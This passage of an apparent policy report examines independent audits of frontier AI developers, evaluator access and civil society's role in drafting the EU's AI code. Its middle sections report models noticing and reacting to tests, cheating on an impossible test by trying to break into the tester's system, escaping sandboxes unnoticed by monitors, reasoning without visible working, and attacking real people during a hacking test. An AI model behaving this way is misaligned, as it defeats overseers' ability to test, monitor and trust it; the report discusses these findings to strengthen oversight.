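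| Public assessors | The assessor needs no clients and can have legal powers to compel evidence | Taxpayers or a levy must fund scarce specialists, who may face political pressure |

Rotating auditors looks like the weakest safeguard when used alone. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next client could also choose a lenient auditor. Rotation is more useful if someone other than the client picks the replacement.

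Random assignment and pooled fees are more promising, and they should be combined. A regulator could draw an auditor for each developer from a list of qualified organisations, keep that auditor in place for two or three years, and let the developer object only if there is a real conflict of interest. Fees would probably have to rise. Gujarat's central fund paid nearly twice the usual price because the usual price didn't cover an honest audit. Even a higher fee would be small compared with the billions that the largest developers spend on AI.

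Auditors' liability is harder to get right. The July FRONTIER Act would shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would keep insurance affordable but give them one less reason to be careful. Unlimited liability would have little extra effect on a small firm that could never pay for a catastrophe. As a compromise, the law could hold auditors liable for gross negligence up to a fixed sum and let officials require insurance for that amount, though victims of a large disaster would still recover only a fraction of their losses.

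Public assessors make most sense for investigating serious incidents. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Other officials already have some of this power. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. But a prosecutor's office may lack the expertise to interpret thousands of transcripts, and CAISI's troubles show that a specialist agency can depend heavily on the politicians above it.

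None of these remedies works well if the developer decides what the auditor may examine and publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A frontier AI law could specify the questions that every audit must answer and let an official settle disputes over redactions. The official would need enough expertise to judge whether publishing a detail would be dangerous or only embarrass the developer, and settling disputes would delay publication.

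## Can outsiders see and measure enough to judge a model?

An auditor assigned and paid by the government can still approve a dangerous model if the developer shows the auditor too little or the auditor's tests don't measure what matters. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, and developers and auditors are still arguing over what an auditor needs to see.

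### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. She asks it to, as any customer could, and it refuses. She now knows a little about the safeguards, but not whether the model has the ability. If the developer gives her a version without safeguards, she can measure the ability directly. She could learn from internal records whether the developer had already found the same thing and what it decided to do. She has to observe internal use to find out whether the developer's staff are running the version without safeguards with internet access.

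| Access | What an assessor can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released model behaves, and how easily a customer can get past its safeguards | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability; anything about unreleased models |
| Deeper technical access, such as a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning or its weights | What the model can do for someone who has defeated the safeguards; signs inside the model that it suspects a test | Whether the developer did its own tests properly and acted on the results |
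| Internal documents and staff | What the developer knew, when it knew it and how it decided | Whether the records are complete; how people and AI agents in the company really use the model |
| Observation of internal use | How the model behaves in real work, and whether staff follow the rules | Rare behaviour that hasn't happened yet; behaviour that leaves no trace in the logs |

An assessor can have one kind of access without the others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to trust the evidence behind it.

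METR, where the three work, has since gained much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. People call this embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and question employees directly.

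Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, underrates documents. He told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that they would get no more done with a million documents than with none. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and reported three. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It found the set because it was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, to examine. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

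All of this access is voluntary, and a developer can withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never skipped AISI before. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access.

### When a model suspects a test

Even an assessor with full access has to rely on tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that let people monitor a model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese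 news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

A model that wonders whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily conclude that it is, or behave better as a result. But testers have almost no runs without such suspicion to compare with the rest. Suppose a certifier runs a model 500 times in a simulated office and sees no sabotage. If each run is a fair sample of the model's normal behaviour, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of runs, or about 0.6% for 500 runs. But if the model considered in 480 of them that it might be in a test, and this could have changed what it did, only 20 runs remain, which are compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 14%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 20 without writing it down.

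Based on such tests, a certifier could truthfully state that the model did nothing wrong in 500 trials. To certify that it would behave the same way in a real office, the certifier would also need records of real use and evidence that the company's controls would hold if the model did misbehave.

Access to a model's internal workings can help evaluators judge it. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. They found strong evidence of this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because readers can't correct for the change without knowing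 its direction. An evaluator with the same tools could try to suppress the internal signs of suspicion and repeat the tests.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory without special access, found a related effect when it gave models identical tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's head, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

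A bad result is more informative than a good one. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believed nothing was real.

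### Cheating, hidden reasoning and missing scenarios

Models also cheat on tests. UK AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to count cheating attempts, but treats the totals as minimums because the monitor may miss some. An assessor can learn very little about the ability being tested from a score that includes undetected cheating.

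Watching a model at work is getting harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. That works less well if the model can think without writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about six minutes.

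AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Action logs are still useful, especially for catching long and complicated misconduct, but an outsider who sees only logs may miss simpler misconduct.

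Testers can't anticipate every situation either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated frontier laboratory, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. When UK AISI tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither began any sabotage unprompted. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

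Chiodo's remedy is to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that samples of ordinary use can't warn of a problem before it first occurs. Both are right, so an assessor needs artificial tests for dangers that would be intolerable even if they occurred only once, and records of real use to check whether those tests were realistic.

### Conditions for a useful assessment

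The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise and neglect the harms that affect people most. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, is most concerned with what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She and her colleagues also point out that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes, and so may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. An evaluator could have on-site access and every document about biological weapons, and still have no mandate to examine whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

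Bogen was one of more than 100 people who signed an open letter in September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Other signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the developer, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
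- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The developer can't retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one on one.

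The last condition defines "enough" access in a practical way. Nobody has to list in advance every record an evaluator might want, because the company has already decided what its own risk team needs. But a company that withholds information from its risk team could lawfully withhold it from the evaluator too.

Outsiders also need the expertise to use their access. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since it can't audit work that none of its members understands. No small nonprofit could meet that standard alone, which is another reason to give several organisations access.

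### Researchers without an invitation

Independent researchers choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's permission, while embedded evaluators answer the questions in their agreement with the developer. Transluce discovered from outside the companies that models adapt to the person asking, and cheema found the gap in Anthropic's account by reading a document the company had published. Researchers can therefore serve as a separate check on both auditors and developers. In their letter, the evaluators accordingly ask companies for broader access for independent researchers in addition to embedded teams.

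These researchers take a legal risk. A developer's terms of use may forbid the probing that a safety test involves, which lets the developer close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators. American law protects them only in part. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover research into bias or dangerous advice. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't help outside researchers either, because it covers only employees.

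A statute could protect researchers who avoid customers' data and who give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it. The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Lawmakers could address this by basing protection on what a person did, such as reporting the flaw promptly, rather than on whether they hold a university post.

The European Union gave some researchers an official position in June 2026, when it appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel, Stan reports. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects the members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions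 for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

After an alert from the expert panel, the Commission may demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't compel a developer to do anything, so it has to ask the Commission to request any information it needs. The experts may therefore have little more than public access and published research to go on when they decide whether to issue an alert, although the alert could lead to a much deeper inspection. Even so, they have more influence than an American researcher would have under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials ignore an incident report from the public.

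### Employees as a source of information

The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what information was involved.

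The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

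Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, and both accounts may be partly right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator exactly what it needs. Either way, colleagues whom METR interviews next year will have reason to say less.

An evaluator who depends on individual employees is in a weak position, because SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't extend to warnings given to a private evaluator. The evaluators' letter would shield evaluators from retaliation, but it doesn't expressly protect the staff who talk to them. A law could protect those staff by treating licensed evaluators as authorised recipients of safety information. Evaluators should also be able to retrieve records themselves, so that no employee has to decide alone what is safe to hand over.

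### Models that never reach the public

Employees matter even more when outsiders can't use the model. METR's investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so they had to rely on OpenAI's records and staff to understand it.

A pre-release check would never happen for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, lets its AI agents use it from February to write code for the next model, and decides in September not to release it. OpenAI's proposed government evaluation would not apply, because it takes place before public release, and neither would SB 53's duty to publish a risk assessment with each new model. The state would get only the company's own quarterly summaries about internal use. An outside assessment every six months would cover the model by the end of July, after almost half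 a year of use.

Release may not be the most dangerous moment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before internal use and monitors it afterwards. For several kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, the company argues that its own use of a model is more likely to lead to catastrophe than customers' use is. If so, a check at release is aimed at the less likely source of this danger.

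The law could instead require a check before a developer first uses a model extensively inside the company. Developers would object, with some reason, that they produce many versions during training and can't wait for an outside assessment of each. A narrower trigger might work better, such as the first time a model runs without close supervision and can change the company's code or security systems. The assessor would then need continuing access to logs and staff, because the model's tasks and permissions would keep changing.

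### Secrecy, security and on-site review

Wider access also creates risks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, a method for defeating safeguards or the model's weights, or could run a dangerous test badly. All four break-ins that Anthropic found occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own accident in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of the work around the end of September. If a government institute needed these precautions, a small charity probably would too.

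The industry has responded by keeping access conditional. The Frontier Model Forum supports assessments that are secure, fit for purpose and take place "where appropriate", which lets a developer decide that an assessment isn't appropriate. On-site review addresses most of these concerns better. The evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment, so the weights and raw records never leave. The think tank interface has argued that the EU's code of practice could create a similar protected setting, in which outsiders examine a model without exposing commercial secrets. Neither arrangement prevents evaluators from remembering what they have read, but companies already face the same risk when employees change jobs.

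What evaluators may publish is harder to settle. Anthropic reserves the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though Amodei has said it could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company which starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety", since no one should publish working instructions for an attack. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company does. The evaluators' letter proposes a time limit on redaction and would confine it to a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. An evaluator should also have an absolute right to say that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. METR, for example, stated in its October review that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the text but had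 removed nothing.

Evaluators who work on site may come to like their hosts. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A second team that works elsewhere, never meets the developer's staff and receives the same records through a secure connection could check the first team's conclusions. The developer would then have to trust two groups of outsiders with its secrets.

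## Does participation give civil society real influence?

Even evaluators with full access to a model have to decide which harms to look for, and the people at risk may disagree with their choice. Governments and AI companies have invited such people, or groups that speak for them, to help write the rules. Participants have real influence if they can:

- obtain the information that the decision-makers rely on
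- get a text or a decision changed
- challenge the result and receive a reasoned answer

A group's influence over a text is hard to prove. When a group asks for a new clause and the clause appears, the drafters may have had other reasons for adding it. A group can also have influence when nothing changes, if the text would have got worse without the group's involvement.

### How the EU wrote its code

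Drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ran from September 2024 to July 2025. The code details how developers can meet their broadly worded duties under the AI Act. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) was open to developers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts.

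Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Independent experts chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance of risk. Each group was due to meet three times to discuss successive drafts. The Commission had appointed thirteen of these experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text.

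Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs because, the Commission said, the code was mainly addressed to developers. The Commission promised all participants high-level minutes of these discussions.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes how this worked in practice. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but about 350 of them had no access to the developers' workshops. Sources said they never received the promised minutes. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and some of their sources were anonymous, but several participants spoke on the record.

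In the general meetings, participants typed questions into an online tool beforehand and voted on them. Officials normally took the ten most popular. Nobody could unmute or post a comment, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the only way to react to a speaker was with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one. She wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

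*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which described the workshops where developers spoke to the chairs directly as an addition to the meetings open to everyone. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. The other participants did outnumber developers, but they couldn't attend the workshops.

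Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the process. One of them, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a problem from a democratic point of view. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. The consultants didn't write the code, but their summaries could affect which objections the chairs noticed.

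### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft, from December 2024, with the third, from March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of several other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Carry out "copyright due diligence" | Make reasonable efforts to get adequate information |
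| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Under the third draft, a developer had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical wording, which suggests that lobbying caused it but doesn't prove it. The companies argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, and the chairs may simply have agreed with them.

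In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), participants protested that the third draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, thought the draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act.

The chairs thanked participants in almost the same words in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for "extremely helpful" feedback that had led to "substantial changes". These statements don't identify whose feedback had changed what. After the third draft, the organisers held a workshop for civil society, where, according to Van der Geest, officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

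Participants also had little time to comment. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* gave the week of 17 February as the likely date for the third draft. The third draft came out on 11 March, and written comments were due by 30 March. A large company can assign several lawyers to a draft for those nineteen days, but many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process.

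Industry wasn't satisfied either. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Euronews (2025) reported that the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In June, as drafting neared its end, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters struck the right balance, because one side may have had much better grounds.

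The final code gives copyright holders some protection, since developers promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data and to exclude websites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission. Civil society groups therefore had some influence over the text, or at least shared some of its aims, but they failed to stop the third draft from weakening the protections they cared about most.

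### A code that companies could refuse to sign

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but those that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements another way. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by the end of July 2025, and Meta had refused.

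Developers had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". This power was limited, since a company that refused to sign was still subject to the Act, but no civil society group had comparable power. When the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued without it.

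Challenging the finished code has also proved difficult. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argues that the code breaks the Act by exempting developers that lack the data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). When he raised this with the Commission, it replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate.

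Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudswoman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* lists her questions, including why the Commission thinks it can't assess individual parts of the code. An ombudsman can demand an explanation and recommend a change but can't rewrite the text. If an elected legislator needs this much effort to get one clause reviewed, a small charity is unlikely to do better.

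### How the EU has applied the code in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers began.

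According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that any person or organisation can use the complaint tool to report a suspected violation within the office's exclusive authority. This gives outsiders a way to start a challenge, although they may lack the evidence to support it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

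By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about how many safety incidents they had experienced, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. They also ask the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary.

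Officials and experts are still deciding what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, which requires a developer to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks. Groups that worked on the drafts could lose much of what they won if they have no part in these later decisions.

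Civil society groups have seats on a new Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and national governments on the EU's AI Act. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch to represent non-commercial views, and one from a Portuguese analytics company to represent commercial ones. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented the subjects on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. Members also discussed the forum's future work, so they may gain more control of the agenda. For now, civil society groups have a continuing role but can only advise, which is less than Talpin's test of co-governance requires.

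### Asking the public how a model should behave

AI companies have also consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its model, Claude. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform that shows where groups with different opinions agree.

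Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. The public could therefore change a product slightly, but Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to adopt.

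For *Collective alignment* (2025), a successor with a wider reach, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement and new guidance on political content.

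| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Collective alignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 Americans | More than 1,000 people, originally from over 50 countries |
| Starting point | Participants' own proposals, with some examples to begin | A document OpenAI had already written |
| What changed | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Parts of the Model Spec |
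| Who decided what to adopt | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's experiment affected the company's rules more directly but gave participants less control over the questions. In a follow-up study on its alignment blog, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good answer and let them add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so participants couldn't rally support for an idea the company had missed, which Polis allowed. Neither experiment gave people a way to appeal if the company rejected their ideas.

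### Why a right to challenge may matter more

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that participatory exercises need to be accompanied by ways to contest decisions, because a vote favours the majority and a discussion that aims for consensus can hide the objections of people who gave up or never took part. It also warns that companies can keep awkward subjects off the agenda. Interviews with AI practitioners suggest that companies tend to ask the public narrow questions late in development, after deciding what to build.

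Suppose a model gives unreliable medical advice in a language that 2% of its users speak. A representative panel of 1,000 users would include about 20 who speak it. Even if all 20 complained, the other 980 might sincerely rank a different problem higher. If those speakers had a right to a reasoned answer to their complaint, they could get one without winning a vote first.

Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for contestability: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and outsiders need information from independent sources. The EU code does poorly on each. To organise, Pfister Fetz had to identify potential allies from names on a screen. The Commission appointed the drafters, helped to approve their text and now enforces the Act, so a critic of the code must first persuade the institution that endorsed it. Outsiders still depend heavily on developers for information about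 incidents.

Consultation can prevent a mistake before it harms anyone, which a later complaint cannot do. Companies can also use rights of challenge, and they have more lawyers than civil society groups. But consultation and rights of challenge work better together. If the chairs of the drafting process had been required to publish a reasoned answer to each major objection, participants would have learned more from the process and had something specific to contest.

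### Whether to stay or leave

*Scoping AI Governance* warns that companies with too much influence over shared rules can end up deciding what the law means and then applying it to themselves. Legal scholars call this "legal endogeneity". The third draft came close to it on discrimination. Developers pressed for narrower duties in meetings that others couldn't attend, and would then have decided which risks were foreseeable enough to fall under those duties.

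Critics could conclude that civil society should refuse to take part, as Reporters Without Borders did. The counterargument is that companies would then face even less opposition. One representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials could use the groups' presence to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might be lower if the groups left. *Scoping AI Governance* also argues that shared regulation can restrain industry if governments do it properly.

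Staying in the process seems right when a group can still obtain information and publish its objections. The groups that protested against the third draft did both, and could describe from experience how the process had treated them. Leaving makes more sense once officials have ruled out further changes but still want to advertise the group's participation. A group with a large following also has more to gain from leaving, because people notice its departure.

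### Who speaks for the public

"Civil society" covers groups with different aims. In the EU these included authors who wanted payment, children's charities, defenders of press freedom, and researchers worried about catastrophic risks. Their aims don't necessarily conflict, but drafters with little time can satisfy one group and neglect another. A safety group might accept a weaker copyright chapter in return for stricter tests of loss of control, a trade the European Writers' Council would surely reject. On the Advisory Forum, a single co-chair has to represent the views of all the non-commercial members.

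Money makes the differences harder to manage. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* cites research estimating that the digital industry spends more than €150 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. A public fund worth 1% of that could pay for 15 specialists at €100,000 each, which would greatly increase the capacity of groups that have one or two people working on AI. These groups would need protection from whoever funded them. A levy on developers, distributed by an independent body over several years, would be safer than grants that a company or minister could cancel after a critical report.

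The public's lack of expertise is a less serious obstacle to participation than it appears. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests that the public should set values and priorities and leave the technical work to experts. It cites citizens' assemblies on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, and similar panels in Utah. But values and technical work are hard to separate. For example, a seemingly technical phrase such as "reasonably foreseeable" can determine whether anyone checks a model for discrimination. Citizens need advisers who can point this out, and some of those advisers should be independent of the organisers.

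Rose, who works for IBM and used to work for Meta, expects public input to lead to wider adoption of AI, among other benefits. That aim may conflict with what participants want if they conclude that a company should withhold a model. He also cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced digital participation. Those years also included a change of government and the early response to the pandemic, so the rise can't be attributed to participation alone.

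People in countries without a frontier developer have the least influence. Europeans can put pressure on American companies because those companies want to sell in the EU. A small country can apply much less pressure because its market is smaller. OpenAI's survey reached people from more than 50 countries, but an average of only about 20 people per country is far too few to represent a country. International surveys can reveal problems that developers have overlooked, but they don't give respondents the power to make developers fix them.

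### Seats, advocates, assemblies and lawsuits

| Route | Information | Changing the text | Challenging the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on an official body | What officials choose or have to share | By advice, or by vote if the law gives one | Public dissent | A few members speak for many groups, and officials may set the agenda |
| Publicly funded advocates | Time and skill to analyse documents and request more | By detailed argument at each stage | Can prepare complaints and lawsuits | Whoever pays may gain influence over them |
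| Citizens' assembly | Briefings from experts the organisers pick | By recommendations, which may not bind anyone | Little, once the assembly has disbanded | The organisers usually choose the question |
| Right to sue | Evidence that a court orders the other side to produce | Only if a court finds the rule or decision unlawful | A ruling with reasons | Slow and expensive, and useless against a lawful but weak rule |

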